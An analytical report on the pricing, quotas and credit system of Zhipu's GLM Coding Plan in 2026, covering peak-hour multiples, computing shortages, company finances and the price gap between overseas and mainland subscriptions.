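GLM-5.4 customers can also avoid Zhipu's price for cached input, because other companies host the model. ModelIndex listed BaseTen at Zhipu's prices for fresh input and output but 14 cents for cached input. It listed PrimeIntellect at $1.20 for fresh input, 10 cents for cached input and $4.00 for output. With a 90% hit rate, the session would cost $3.10 through BaseTen and $2.50 through PrimeIntellect.

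## What a coding plan buys

Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan pay a flat fee instead of these per-token prices, and their quota refills every five hours and every week. It is hard to tell how much work the fee covers, because that depends on the model, the time of day and the length of each request.

The plan differs from API credit, a prepaid balance that a customer's own programs can spend at the list price. According to *GLM Coding Plan Details*, a page of Zhipu's documentation, subscribers may use the plan only in tools that Zhipu supports, including Claude Code, Cline and OpenCode, and all of those tools share one quota. A company could not use a plan to run a chatbot for its customers, for example. When the quota runs out, the model stops responding until the next refill, and Zhipu does not charge the account balance. Subscribers also have to point their tool at a special server address.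 With the wrong address, they may get an "insufficient balance" error, or pay from their balance for work they thought the plan covered.

A coding plan is also different from a chatbot subscription, which mainly gives a person access to a company's own chat website or app.

The plan also does not guarantee a particular model. *Overview*, Zhipu's guide to the overseas plan, says requests for GLM-5.1 now go automatically to GLM-5.3. API customers could still buy GLM-5.1 by name in the autumn.

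### The quota in April 2026

Zhipu has sold three generations of the plan, which it calls V1, V2 and the credits-based plan. New subscribers in April got V2. The *Plan Update Announcement* (2026), which Zhipu published later, lists V2's quotas as approximate numbers of prompts. A prompt is one user request, and Zhipu estimated that answering it takes 15 to 20 calls to the model.

| V2 plan | Prompts per five hours | Prompts per week | Estimated model calls per week |
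|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 80 | 400 | 6,000–8,000 |
| Pro | 400 | 2,000 | 30,000–40,000 |
| Max | 1,600 | 8,000 | 120,000–160,000 |

The mainland plan had the same quotas. BigModel's *老用户权益说明* (2026), the Chinese version of the announcement, differs only in its estimate of 15 to 30 calls per prompt.

The prompt counts are only a rough guide, because Zhipu seems to have measured use in tokens. jia.je's *Coding Plan*, a log of changes to Chinese coding plans, includes a January test of the V1 Lite plan that found a limit of 40 million input and output tokens per five hours. Zhipu's usage interface showed the same number. V1 Lite nominally allowed 120 prompts in that time, so each prompt equaled about 333,000 tokens, or 17,000 to 22,000 per model call.

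Real requests are often much longer. The median request in the TraceLab data contained about 120,000 tokens, nearly all of them cached. At that size, a prompt with 15 to 20 calls uses 1.8 to 2.4 million tokens, equal to five to seven of Zhipu's nominal prompts. If V2 kept the same number of tokens per prompt, a Lite subscriber in a long session would get 11 to 15 prompts every five hours instead of 80. Zhipu stopped displaying token counts in February, so subscribers could no longer check this directly.

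V2's weekly limit reduced maximum usage far more than its lower five-hour limit did. According to jia.je, Zhipu cut the five-hour quotas by a third on 12 February, added a weekly limit equal to four full five-hour quotas two days later, and raised that to five on 16 February. V1 had no weekly limit, so a Lite subscriber who kept an agent running day and night could theoretically use 5.76 billion tokens in 30 days. If the token allowance also fell by a third, the maximum on V2 was about 571 million, or 90% less. Someone who programmed for a few hours a day might have noticed only the lower five-hour limit.

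Many V1 subscriptions were still running in April. Zhipu turned off their automatic renewal on 30 April and gave the affected subscribers two months of the equivalent V2 plan.

### Multiples for GLM-5.1 and the time of day

GLM-5.1 used up the quota faster than older models did. Lushbinary's *Using GLM-5.1 with Claude Code, OpenCode & Coding Agents* (2026), a software consultancy's setup guide published on 8 April, lists GLM-5.1 usage as counting against the quota at three times the normal rate during peak hours and twice the normal rate at other times, with a promotion that lowered the off-peak rate to normal through April. The guide is not the best source for Zhipu's rules, but jia.je recorded the same regular multiples for GLM-5 and the same promotion for GLM-5-Turbo. On 27 April, Zhipu extended the promotion to the end of June.

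At peak, then, a Lite subscriber's 80 prompts became about 27 with GLM-5.1, and the weekly 400 became 133.

The regular quota multiples roughly followed API prices. The earlier example session, with 1 million fresh input tokens, 9 million cached ones and 100,000 output tokens, costs $4.18 on GLM-5.1 and $1.81 on GLM-4.7, a ratio of 2.3. GLM-4.7 used the quota at the base rate. With the promotion, GLM-5.1 used no more quota than GLM-4.7 outside peak hours.

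Peak hours ran from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing and Singapore time (UTC+8). In April they applied every day, and Zhipu did not make weekends off-peak until 30 July.

The next table shows the window in local time for April. The average multiple is for a developer who uses GLM-5.1 evenly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on a weekday while the promotion is in force.

| City | Peak hours, local time | Peak hours in the working day | Average multiple |
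|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 0 | 1.00 |
| Berlin | 8 a.m. to noon | 3 | 1.67 |
| Beijing | 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 4 | 1.89 |

A developer in New York could therefore get 67% more work out of the same quota than one in Berlin, and 89% more than one in Beijing. The Berlin developer could avoid the multiple by running heavy jobs in the afternoon. In winter, when the clocks are an hour back, the window runs from 1 to 5 a.m. in New York and from 7 to 11 a.m. in Berlin.

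### What the quota was worth at API prices

Zhipu said V2's monthly quota was worth roughly 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at API prices, after weekly limits. By that measure, the $18 Lite plan covered $270 to $540 of use, or 65 to 129 of the $4.18 sessions. The plan was cheaper than the API for anyone who ran at least five such sessions a month.

The lower end seems more realistic for Lite. At 571 million tokens a month, jia.je's test implies about 57 sessions of GLM-5.1 outside peak hours, worth $236, or 13 times the fee. During peak hours, the same quota would have been worth only $79. These figures assume that V2 gave two-thirds of V1's tokens. They also depend on the mix of tokens. With a cache hit rate of 50% instead of 90%, the off-peak value would be $494.

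Zhipu did not explain why its range of 15 to 30 was so wide, but the larger plans gave more for the money. On the mainland, V2 Max cost 469 yuan a month, 9.6 times as much as Lite at 49 yuan, and had 20 times the quota. Max therefore gave about twice as much use per yuan, and 30 is also twice 15. If Zhipu spaced its overseas fees similarly, 15 may have been the figure for Lite and 30 the figure for Max.

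These amounts are what an API customer would have paid for the same work. They are maximums, and few people use up their quota every week. A subscriber who ran two sessions in a month paid $18 for use that would have cost $8.36 on the API.

### Why Zhipu could sell so much use for so little

Unused quota makes the offer possible. The allowance resets each week without rolling over, and Zhipu does not refund subscriptions. Across more than 242,000 paying developers, those who use little can cover the cost of those who use a lot, as at a gym.

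Serving the model also presumably costs less than the list price. Other hosts later sold GLM-5.1 for up to 36% less than Zhipu, and they would be unlikely to sell at a loss for long.

Whether a plan makes money depends heavily on how many subscribers use everything they can. Suppose that 100 people pay $18 each and that a dollar's worth of use at API prices costs Zhipu 30 cents to provide, which is an assumption because Zhipu does not publish the figure. If 90 subscribers use $15 worth each and ten use $270 worth each, the total is $4,050, and the ten heavy users account for two-thirds of it. Providing that use costs Zhipu $1,215, less than the $1,800 it collects in fees. If 18 of the 100 are heavy users, the cost rises to $1,827 and the plan loses money.

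Coding agents make it easier to become a heavy user because they can work through the night, long after a person typing questions would get tired. Zhipu advertised GLM-5.1 for such long tasks. Flat fees also attract people who expect to use a lot. A weekly limit caps how much Zhipu can lose on any one subscriber, though it doesn't prevent either of these effects.

Spare capacity is another reason for the low price. A data center needs enough chips for its busiest hours, so some sit idle at night, when an extra request costs little more than electricity. Zhipu's multiples and promotions fit this explanation. From 3 September to 7 October, subscribers could use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash model without limit in two of Zhipu's supported tools, ZCode and AutoClaw, but only from 23:00 to 09:00 Singapore time. Those hours are night in China but 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. in New York. Zhipu also charged its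 off-peak rate around the clock from 25 September to 7 October, which included China's Mid-Autumn and National Day holidays.

Overseas subscribers are useful to Zhipu partly because developers in the Americas do most of their work while its Chinese customers are asleep, so the developers' requests can run on machines that would otherwise be less busy. This assumes that the same machines serve both markets. Both plans have the same peak window, which suggests this but does not prove it.

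### Credits since July 2026

On 30 July, Zhipu stopped selling V2 to new subscribers and introduced a plan that counts credits instead of prompts. Its stated reason was transparency: credits depend on the tokens that a subscriber actually uses. The formula is:

credits = (fresh input × 6.9 + cached input × 1.7 + output × 24) ÷ 10,000

These are the multipliers for GLM-5.3, and jia.je's log indicates that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had the same ones. Outside peak hours, Zhipu deducts only half as many credits. The session described above uses:

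(1,000,000 × 6.9 + 9,000,000 × 1.7 + 100,000 × 24) ÷ 10,000 = 2,460 credits at peak, or 1,230 off-peak.

Cached input accounts for 62% of those credits. Resending a 100,000-token conversation uses 17 credits when it is cached and 69 after the cache expires.

There has been some confusion about how long the credits last. 金融界's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026), a news article with a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, gave the allowances as 10,000, 60,000 and 140,000 credits a month. They are in fact weekly. Zhipu's own table lists them as weekly credits, with a separate limit for every five hours:

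| Credits-based plan | Credits per five hours | Credits per week | Sessions per week, peak | Sessions per week, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 2,000 | 10,000 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Pro | 12,000 | 60,000 | 24.4 | 48.8 |
| Max | 28,000 | 140,000 | 56.9 | 113.8 |

A Lite subscriber could not finish one of these sessions at peak within a single five-hour allowance, because the session needs 2,460 credits and the allowance is 2,000.

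Zhipu's claim that subscribers can save up to 92% compared with the API provides an independent check on whether the Max plan's 140,000 credits refill weekly or monthly. The session costs 28.8 yuan at GLM-5.3's mainland API prices. If the credits refill weekly and the subscriber uses them all off-peak, they cover about 14,000 yuan of API use in 30 days. The mainland fee is 1,078 yuan, so the subscriber saves 92%. If the credits refill monthly, the same calculation gives a saving of only 67%.

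The multipliers also closely match the mainland API prices. A million fresh input tokens cost 8 yuan or 690 credits, a million cached ones 2 yuan or 170 credits, and a million output tokens 28 yuan or 2,400 credits. A credit is therefore worth 1.16 to 1.18 fen (hundredths of a yuan) in each case. Zhipu probably derived the credits from its yuan price list. The match with its dollar prices is looser because the dollar price for cached input is lower relative to the others.

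Developers who mainly use GLM-5.3-Flash save much less by subscribing. The same session uses 814 credits on that model, a third as many as on GLM-5.3, but its API price is about a tenth of GLM-5.3's.

The new plan gave overseas Lite subscribers considerably less for their money than V2 did by Zhipu's figures. The fee still started at $18, and GLM-5.3 cost as much on the API as GLM-5.1. Thirty days of Lite credits covered about $73 of use at peak or $146 off-peak, which is four to eight times the fee. Zhipu's figure for V2 was 15 to 30 times.

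Compared with the estimates from jia.je's test, the value fell only from $79 to $73 at peak, but from $236 to $146 off-peak. Off-peak use now consumed half as much quota as peak use, up from a third under V2 with its promotion. That narrowed New York's advantage over Berlin in the working-day example from 67% to 33%. The switch to credits hit developers in the Americas hardest, since they had benefited most from V2's multiples.

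Zhipu let existing V2 subscribers keep their prices and quotas, renew, and move up a tier within V2. Remaining V1 subscribers on the mainland could buy V2 at its old price before their plans expired. Overseas V1 subscribers had to wait until their plans expired and then choose from the plans on sale, although Zhipu honored the half-price migration discount it had given eligible subscribers in April.

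## Why Zhipu raised prices and limited sales

From 23 January to 31 July 2026, Zhipu limited how many people could buy the GLM Coding Plan each day and raised its prices several times. Some evidence supports each of three explanations: Zhipu was short of computing capacity, it spent far more than it earned, and its models had become good enough for customers to pay more. The shortage best explains the sales limits, but it does not explain why GLM-5.1 cost more than GLM-5, which runs on the same machines.

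### The shortage of computing capacity

The limits began after Zhipu's previous flagship, GLM-4.7, attracted more users than the company could serve. Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026) reported on 21 January that Zhipu would cut daily new subscriptions to 20% of the usual number and release each day's batch at 10:00. Existing subscribers could still renew automatically. They had been getting error messages and slow responses, mostly during the weekday afternoon peak.

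The cap slowed the growth in demand but did not reduce the load from existing subscribers. Zhipu therefore also promised to crack down on "malicious" use, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*.

The release of GLM-5 on 12 February made the shortage worse. According to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026), traffic jumped within hours, and Zhipu said simultaneous use had exceeded its capacity. Users queued even though the company had expanded its clusters of Chinese-made chips several times. Zhipu then publicly invited companies with computing power to become partners.

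Zhipu added to the load in March by launching the Claw Plan, a separate subscription for agents. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that this plan gained 400,000 subscribers in 20 days, while the Coding Plan had 242,000 paying developers. The April price increase came only weeks after the launch.

Other Chinese companies faced the same shortage. *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环”* (崔, 2026) attributes it to restrictions on importing advanced chips, weaker domestic chips and a fragmented market in which some data centers leave chips idle. One person it quotes, Zhao Lidong, runs the chip maker Enflame and has an interest in describing the shortage as large. But Zhipu's accounts also suggest that it was buying as much capacity as it could. Its prepayments, mainly for computing services, rose from 116 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.24 billion six months later, according to the *Interim Results Announcement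 for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

Zhipu said that expanding its infrastructure had allowed it to reopen sales on 31 July. *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (吕, 2026) also reports that the company had a 1-gigawatt data center project that used only Chinese AI chips, but does not make clear how much of it was running. A month later, Zhipu reported a cluster of just over 100,000 domestic chips. A gigawatt divided among 100,000 chips is 10 kilowatts each, several times what an AI chip and its cooling normally need, so the gigawatt figure is probably the site's planned capacity.

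Zhipu's capital expenditure in the first half of the year was also too small to pay for such a site. It was 391 million yuan, most of which came from acquiring one company that owned property. Zhipu may be renting the data center, or paying for it with the HK$31.4 billion it raised by selling new shares in July.

Computing power remained limited after the reopening. Liu and Osawa report in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that Zhipu has considered designing its own chip because demand and American export controls limit the computing power it can get.

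### Rationing by queue and by price

A seller that can't meet demand can raise the price until enough buyers drop out, or keep the price and serve whoever comes first. Suppose Zhipu can take on 1,000 new subscribers a day and 5,000 people want the plan at 49 yuan a month. If only 1,000 of them would pay 120 yuan, charging that much would match demand to capacity and bring in 120,000 yuan a month from each day's new subscribers instead of 49,000. At 49 yuan, each new subscriber gets a plan that others would have bought for at least 71 yuan more.

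That difference rewards fast buyers and makes resale profitable. In March 2026, a developer published *智谱 GLM Coding 抢购机器人实战*, which describes a program that logs in to BigModel, watches for plans in stock and clicks the purchase button. The description indicates that a place in the queue was worth some programming effort, but it is not evidence that the program ever bought a plan, because the developer confirms only that it starts, logs in and monitors stock.

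Zhipu both raised prices and limited sales. On 12 February it raised the price of new subscriptions by at least 30%, which Reuters reporters Li and Cash wrote was to accommodate a rapid increase in users. It also cut the five-hour quota that day, and the two changes together raised the price per prompt by 95%, not counting the effect of abolishing the first-purchase discount. The sales limits remained for more than five months, so the higher price was still too low to balance demand with capacity.

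Zhipu cannot control the load on its machines through price alone. A higher flat fee reduces the number of subscribers but not how much each one uses, and it may even leave Zhipu with the heaviest users. It therefore also needs quotas and a limit on the number of subscribers.

A daily limit is also easier to adjust than a price. Zhipu can release more plans on the day new chips start working, while frequent price changes would annoy customers and make subscription costs hard to predict. A young company may prefer to make developers wait rather than lose them to higher prices, since they might stay for years.

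Zhipu exempted existing subscribers from February's price increase. This kept its promises to them, but new customers bore the whole increase.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba made similar changes that spring. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview*, it closed its cheaper Lite plan to new customers on 20 March and stopped renewals on 13 April. That left the Pro plan, at 200 yuan a month. On 1 April it also ended a 50% discount on the first renewal, so a Pro subscriber's first renewal rose from 100 to 200 yuan, though the list price stayed the same. Alibaba also sells a limited number of places, restocked daily at 09:30.

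Alibaba gave a "product upgrade" as its reason for ending the Lite plan. According to jia.je, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, said it gave current subscribers priority because computing resources were tight, and set 20 August as the deadline for renewals.

A common shortage is the likely reason all three companies restricted access within a few months of one another. They sell different models, so the quality of GLM-5.1 cannot be the reason for all three decisions. However, higher prices at one company also make it easier for its competitors to charge more.

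### Revenue, losses and margins

Zhipu also has a financial reason to charge more, since its losses are several times its revenue. The table combines figures from its annual and interim results, in millions of yuan. Online sales include the API and the subscriptions.

| | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 | 191 | 954 |
| Revenue from online sales | 190 | 29 | 825 |
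| Gross margin on online sales | 18.9% | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Research and development | 3,180 | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 4,718 | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted net loss | 3,182 | 1,752 | 1,964 |

Zhipu's revenue grew 131.9% in 2025, but its net loss grew 59.5% to 4.72 billion yuan. It spent more than four times its revenue on research and development alone. CnTechPost reported these figures alongside April's price increase, which could suggest that Zhipu raised prices to cover its losses.

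The gross margin weakens that conclusion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a service, which for Zhipu are mostly computing fees. In 2025, revenue from online sales exceeded those costs by 36 million yuan. Zhipu was therefore not losing money on the average online sale, though it may have lost money on subscribers who used their full quota. Its large losses came mainly from developing new models.

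A price increase could do little to reduce losses of that size. If Zhipu had charged 40% more for its online services in 2025 and kept every customer, it would have earned another 76 million yuan. The services' gross margin would have risen from 18.9% to about 42%, but the extra money would have covered only 1.6% of the net loss. Subscriptions alone were also too small to fund Zhipu's research and development. If all 242,000 developers had paid 49 yuan a month for a year, the total would have been 142 million yuan, or 4.5% of that spending. Many paid more, but not enough to change that conclusion.

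The price increases matter more for growth and margins, which investors watch closely. According to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, analysts expect Zhipu's 2026 revenue to be 5 billion yuan. To reach that, its second-half revenue would have to be more than four times its first-half revenue.

Zhipu's adjusted loss rose by 12.1% in the first half, although its net loss fell by 12.1%. The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the carrying amount of investments that Zhipu had to record as debts until it went public. That last item shrank by 407 million yuan, which accounts for more than the whole fall in the net loss. Gross profit from online sales was 203 million yuan, less than a tenth of research and development spending.

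Zhipu also reported that its average API price had risen by about 101% since the start of the year and that the cost of producing a token had fallen by 80%. Applied to 2025's margin of 18.9%, those changes would produce a margin of about 92%, but Zhipu reported 24.6% for the first half. Part of the gap exists because the half-year includes months before most of the improvement. Subscriptions may explain more of it, because their fees do not rise with use and Zhipu reports that calls to its models through the Coding Plan increased more than 23-fold. The 80% fall may also apply only to its cluster of domestic chips.

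Neither set of results gives the share of revenue from overseas. In the annual results, Zhipu states that revenue came "substantially" from customers in mainland China but gives no breakdown by country. The interim results divide revenue only by type of service and do not separate subscriptions from API sales, so the contribution of the higher overseas subscription fee cannot be calculated. Zhipu's claim to have customers in 218 countries and regions does not show the overseas share either, because a country with a single customer counts as much as China.

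### Why GLM-5.1 cost more than GLM-5

The shortage and the losses are reasons to raise prices in general, but Zhipu charged 40% more for input to GLM-5.1 than to GLM-5 and left the older model's price alone. The user fcMpKYz6Avp5QK asked about this in GLM-5.1's discussion section on Hugging Face, in *Why is the API for GLM-5.1 more expensive than GLM-5*. The user argued that the two models should cost the same to run because they have the same architecture and size and so need the same hardware, and that anyone hosting GLM-5 could replace it with GLM-5.1 at no extra cost. The user wondered whether GLM-5.1 had some hidden technical cost or whether Zhipu was simply charging for a better product.

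The argument has two steps. Equal size implies equal cost per token, and competition between hosts should then bring prices down to that cost.

One objection to the first step is that GLM-5.1 may attract longer tasks. API customers already pay for every extra token, so length matters only if it makes each token more expensive to produce. Longer tasks can do this because the server has to keep more text in memory and the model has to process more of it for each new token. A reply in the discussion quotes ChatGPT as saying that the cost also depends on the length of requests, how many the server processes together and how well its cache works. Zhipu's mainland price list has higher rates for long requests, which supports this. Overseas, Zhipu charged the same price whatever the length, so it might have needed a higher price for a model that people use for longer tasks.

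That could explain part of the difference, but Zhipu has not published request lengths for the two models. A request of the same length should still cost about the same on either model.

Scarce capacity is a better objection to the second step. When every machine is busy, serving one customer means turning another away, so the real cost of a token includes what the other customer would have paid. Prices can then stay far above the cost of electricity and chips. But a GLM-5 token occupies the same machines for about as long as a GLM-5.1 token, so if scarcity were the only reason, Zhipu should have raised both prices.

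Zhipu might have left GLM-5's price unchanged to avoid upsetting existing customers, just as it exempted existing subscribers in February. A new model lets a company charge more without disrupting existing customers' budgets. In that case, Zhipu would have wanted higher prices because of the shortage and used the release of GLM-5.1 to introduce them on the new model.

The remaining possibility is that Zhipu set the price by how useful the model is. GLM-5.1 scored only 3.3 percentage points higher than GLM-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a small difference for 40% more money. But a developer also has to consider what a failure costs. The job used earlier to compare list prices costs $1.24 more on GLM-5.1 if both models use the same number of tokens. If the newer model's chance of success is higher by the same 3.3 points, it is worth the extra money when a failed attempt costs the developer more than:

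$1.24 ÷ 0.033 = about $38

That is plausible for a programmer who would lose an hour to a failed attempt, but GLM-5 is the better buy for someone who can run the task again. The benchmark result also may not carry over to a developer's own projects. One participant in the discussion called GLM-5.1 a disaster that failed at ordinary tasks.

Zhipu favors this explanation in its financial reports. In its interim results, it describes the price increases as keeping pace with its models' intelligence, and in its annual results it argues that the company with the best model has pricing power. As a listed company, Zhipu has an incentive to persuade investors of this, and it gave a different reason when it announced February's subscription increase. The annual results also cite customers' "computing power panic" as proof of the models' value, but a shortage would cause the same panic.

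JP Morgan analyst Olivia Xu, quoted by the investment platform Longport, regards the simultaneous rise in prices and use as the clearest sign that Zhipu's models are competitive. The rise certainly shows growing demand, but demand for coding agents was growing everywhere in early 2026, and Zhipu itself says the agent program OpenClaw set off a "frenzy" of token use. Zhipu left GLM-5's price unchanged although the general boom affected both GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, which is stronger evidence that it prices its models by usefulness.

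Later events also suggest that neither capacity nor running costs was the main reason for the increase. If either had been, Zhipu should have reversed some of it after reopening sales in July and reporting much lower costs. Instead, it kept its flagship API price and gave new subscribers less use for the same fee. Zhipu did offer a cheaper option in August, but through a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

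### Open weights as a limit on the price

Because many other companies can host GLM-5.1, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all integrated GLM-5 within a day of its release.

In practice, the pressure was slow and incomplete. On 11 May, SiliconFlow's *GLM-5 vs GLM-5.1* (2026) listed GLM-5 below Zhipu's prices, at $0.95 for input and $2.55 for output, but listed GLM-5.1 at exactly Zhipu's prices of $1.40 and $4.40. SiliconFlow had not paid to develop either model, so it was evidently charging 47% more for input and 73% more for output on GLM-5.1 because customers would pay it.

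OpenRouter's prices later in the year are a harder test of the Hugging Face user's argument. In late November and early December, after eight months of competition, the lowest offers for both models were well below Zhipu's prices, but GLM-5.1 still cost about 50% more than GLM-5. The cheapest offers may differ in speed or reliability, so the gap is not an exact measure of what customers think the newer model is worth.

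Other companies that host Zhipu's models have little reason to undercut Zhipu if they can already sell all their computing capacity at its price. Zhipu can also delay competition from these hosts by giving subscribers a model before releasing the weights, as it did with GLM-5.1, or prevent it by keeping the weights closed, as it did with GLM-5-Turbo.

Other hosts find it even harder to compete with the subscription. By the earlier estimate, an $18 Lite plan covered about $236 of GLM-5.1 use outside peak hours at Zhipu's API prices. A host that charged 36% less for every kind of token would still have to bill about $151 for the same work. To match the plan, it would have to charge a flat fee too, attract enough light users to cover the cost of heavy ones, and use machines that would otherwise be idle.

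According to its interim results, Zhipu collects records of long agent tasks through its "developer ecosystem" to train later models. If subscriptions are one source of those records, Zhipu also has a reason to accept a lower profit on them, since it can make better use of the records than a company that only hosts models. The results announcement does not specify how much of this data comes from subscribers.

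Alibaba, for example, can offer something similar. Its Pro plan includes GLM-5, with up to 90,000 requests a month and no higher rate for that model. Under the spring promotion, Zhipu's V2 Pro plan allowed an estimated 129,000 to 171,000 calls to GLM-5.1 in 30 days outside peak hours, but only 43,000 to 57,000 at peak. Alibaba's quota could be larger for a developer in China who works during the afternoon peak, although it covers the older model and Alibaba also limits daily sales.

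Zhipu therefore had more room to raise subscription fees than API prices, which fits the larger increase in its overseas subscription fee in April.

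## The price gap between overseas and mainland plans

In April 2026 Zhipu raised the fees for its overseas plan by 80% to 140% and left its mainland fees unchanged. At April's exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar, overseas subscribers then paid 2.3 to 3.3 times as much as mainland subscribers for the same quota. The gap lasted until 30 July, when Zhipu raised the mainland fees for new buyers to roughly the overseas level.

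### The launch offers and the February increase

The overseas and mainland Lite plans started at almost the same price. Zhipu first sold the overseas plan for $9 a quarter, or $3 a month. TechRounder's *is the glm coding plan lite still available for 9 per quarter* covers the end of that offer. The mainland plan cost 20 yuan ($2.93) a month, according to gfish-home's *Claude Alternative Alert*, a promotional post from 1 January 2026. Both were introductory prices, and the regular mainland fee was 40 yuan.

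Zhipu ended the introductory offers on 12 February and changed its regular fees. Based on jia.je's figures, the mainland price of Lite rose 22.5%, from 40 to 49 yuan, and Max rose 17%, from 400 to 469, but Pro fell 25.5%, from 200 to 149. These changes do not match the increase of at least 30% that Li and Cash reported from Zhipu's statement.

The 30% figure makes more sense for first-time buyers, who also lost the introductory discount. Their price for Lite rose 145%, from 20 to 49 yuan. If Pro and Max had also been half price at first, their starting fees rose by 49% and 135%, respectively.

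The new regular fees and that day's cut in the five-hour quota together raised the price per prompt by 84% on Lite, 12% on Pro and 76% on Max. A uniform 30% fee increase with the same quota cut would have raised it by 95%.

The new overseas fees were about $10 for Lite, $30 for Pro and $80 for Max. With these fees, the overseas plans already cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the mainland ones two months before GLM-5.1's release.

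### The April increase

jia.je dates the second overseas increase to 12 April, while remio's *The GLM Coding Plan Went Viral in North America*, a software company's blog post, dates it to 11 April. The difference is probably due to time zones. The same post puts Zhipu's February announcement on 11 February, also a day earlier than the report from Beijing. Either way, the overseas fees rose three or four days after CnTechPost reported the higher API price.

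| Plan | Overseas fee before and after | Mainland fee | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $10, then $18 | 49 yuan ($7.17) | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Pro | $30, then $72 | 149 yuan ($21.82) | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Max | $80, then $160 | 469 yuan ($68.67) | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Machine Heart's *Why Foreign Developers Rush to China’s GLM Coding Plan* also reports the increase for Max and describes the overseas version as more than twice as expensive. That is right for Max but understates the gap for Pro.

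Pro's old fee is the least certain figure in the table. In *Re-evaluating the ROI of GLM-5.1 Pro After a Massive Price Hike*, a subscriber, CharmPic, complained that a year of Pro had gone from $180 to more than $680. The $180 is half of twelve $30 payments, which would fit a half-price introductory offer. The later amount fits twelve $72 payments less 20% for paying yearly, or $691.20. The new price was about 3.8 times the old one, an increase of roughly 280%, though the post calls the change both a threefold increase and a 600% jump.

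At the end of April, TechRounder listed the overseas Lite plan at $48.60 a quarter and $172.80 a year, 10% and 20% less than paying monthly. Zhipu gave the same discounts on the mainland, so the percentage gap was the same for every billing period.

The gap had narrowed slightly by July. HyScaler's *GLM's Coding Plan* listed the same overseas base fees but larger discounts of 10% for monthly billing, 20% for quarterly and 30% for yearly, which brought a month of Lite to $16.20. *2026国内AI编程订阅横评* (天天时讯广角, 2026) still listed mainland discounts of 10% for a quarter and 20% for a year. With monthly billing, the three overseas plans cost 2.3, 3.0 and 2.1 times as much as their mainland equivalents.

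Overseas V1 subscribers who qualified for the half-price migration discount avoided the increase for a while. They paid $9 a month for Lite, less than a new subscriber had paid before April.

### Price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging groups of buyers different prices for the same product for reasons other than cost, as cinemas do when they sell cheaper tickets to students. For it to work, the seller needs some pricing power, or the group charged more will go to a competitor. The seller also needs a way to separate the groups, and resale has to be difficult, or buyers charged less will supply everyone else.

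A simple example shows why a company might want two prices. Suppose that 1,000 developers abroad and 1,000 on the mainland are considering a plan. At $18 a month, 600 of those abroad and 200 of those on the mainland would buy it. At $7, 900 in each market would. The seller's monthly revenue is:

One price of $7: 1,800 × $7 = $12,600

One price of $18: 800 × $18 = $14,400

Separate prices: 600 × $18 + 900 × $7 = $17,100

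Separate prices bring in the most revenue, and 700 more people get the plan than at a single price of $18. But the seller loses $11 for every overseas customer who buys the mainland plan. If at least 246 of the 600 overseas customers do so, charging everyone $18 brings in more. That threshold would be lower if the cost of serving the 700 extra subscribers were included.

Zhipu met the first two conditions. Other hosts of GLM-5.1 had difficulty matching its subscription, which gave Zhipu some pricing power. It also sold the two plans on separate websites, in different currencies and through different payment systems.

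The separate pricing was vulnerable to resale. According to remio, the mainland plan worked abroad without any technical restriction, so anyone who could pay for it could use it. The need for a Chinese payment method and the daily limit on mainland sales held back some buyers.

### The "passport tax" argument

Some developers called the gap a "passport tax". As remio presents it, the complaint has three premises:

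1. Overseas and mainland subscribers get the same product.
2. Both cost Zhipu the same to serve.
3. The only remaining difference is where the buyer lives or how the buyer pays.

Overseas subscribers therefore pay extra only because of the website and payment method they use, so "overseas" is a slightly misleading label. A German in Shanghai with a Chinese payment account is better placed to get the lower price than a Chinese citizen in Berlin without one.

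The overseas and mainland plans were nearly equivalent, with the same quotas and access to Zhipu's flagship models. But the mainland plan was harder to get because subscribers had to compete for a daily batch, while developers could subscribe to the overseas plan at any hour. Overseas subscribers got some convenience for the higher fee.

The same quota could also cover more work abroad because of Zhipu's peak hours. Lite cost 2.5 times as much abroad as in Beijing for the same quota. For the amount of work in the earlier working-day example, it cost a developer in New York only about 1.3 times as much as one in Beijing, and a developer in Berlin 2.2 times as much. The extra work per quota matters only to people who use up their quota.

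Zhipu does not publish its costs by region, so API prices are the best available evidence on the second premise. If overseas customers cost much more to serve, Zhipu should also charge them much more per token. The earlier session with a 90% cache hit rate costs $4.22 at the mainland prices that jia.je lists for long requests to GLM-5.1, and $4.18 at Zhipu's dollar prices. Computing costs are therefore unlikely to explain why the subscription cost more than twice as much abroad.

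Taxes do not explain the price gap either. Chinese consumer prices normally include value-added tax, which is 6% for services of this kind. Without it, the mainland Lite plan costs $6.77. Even if the $18 overseas fee included a European tax of 25%, Zhipu would keep $14.40, still 2.1 times the mainland amount.

Payment fees are higher for international cards, but not by enough to explain the price gap. If each payment costs Zhipu 5% plus 30 cents, it loses $1.20 on an $18 subscription, about a ninth of the price difference between the two Lite plans.

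Customer support and fraud may also cost Zhipu more abroad, where it deals with many languages and legal systems. But these costs should be similar for subscribers on every plan. The price gap was $10.83 a month for Lite, $50.18 for Pro and $91.33 for Max. Support and fraud costs probably don't explain why the gap for Max was over eight times the gap for Lite.

The second premise is therefore probably close to true, at least for the larger plans. Cost differences might account for a dollar or two of the gap on Lite and a small share of it on Pro and Max.

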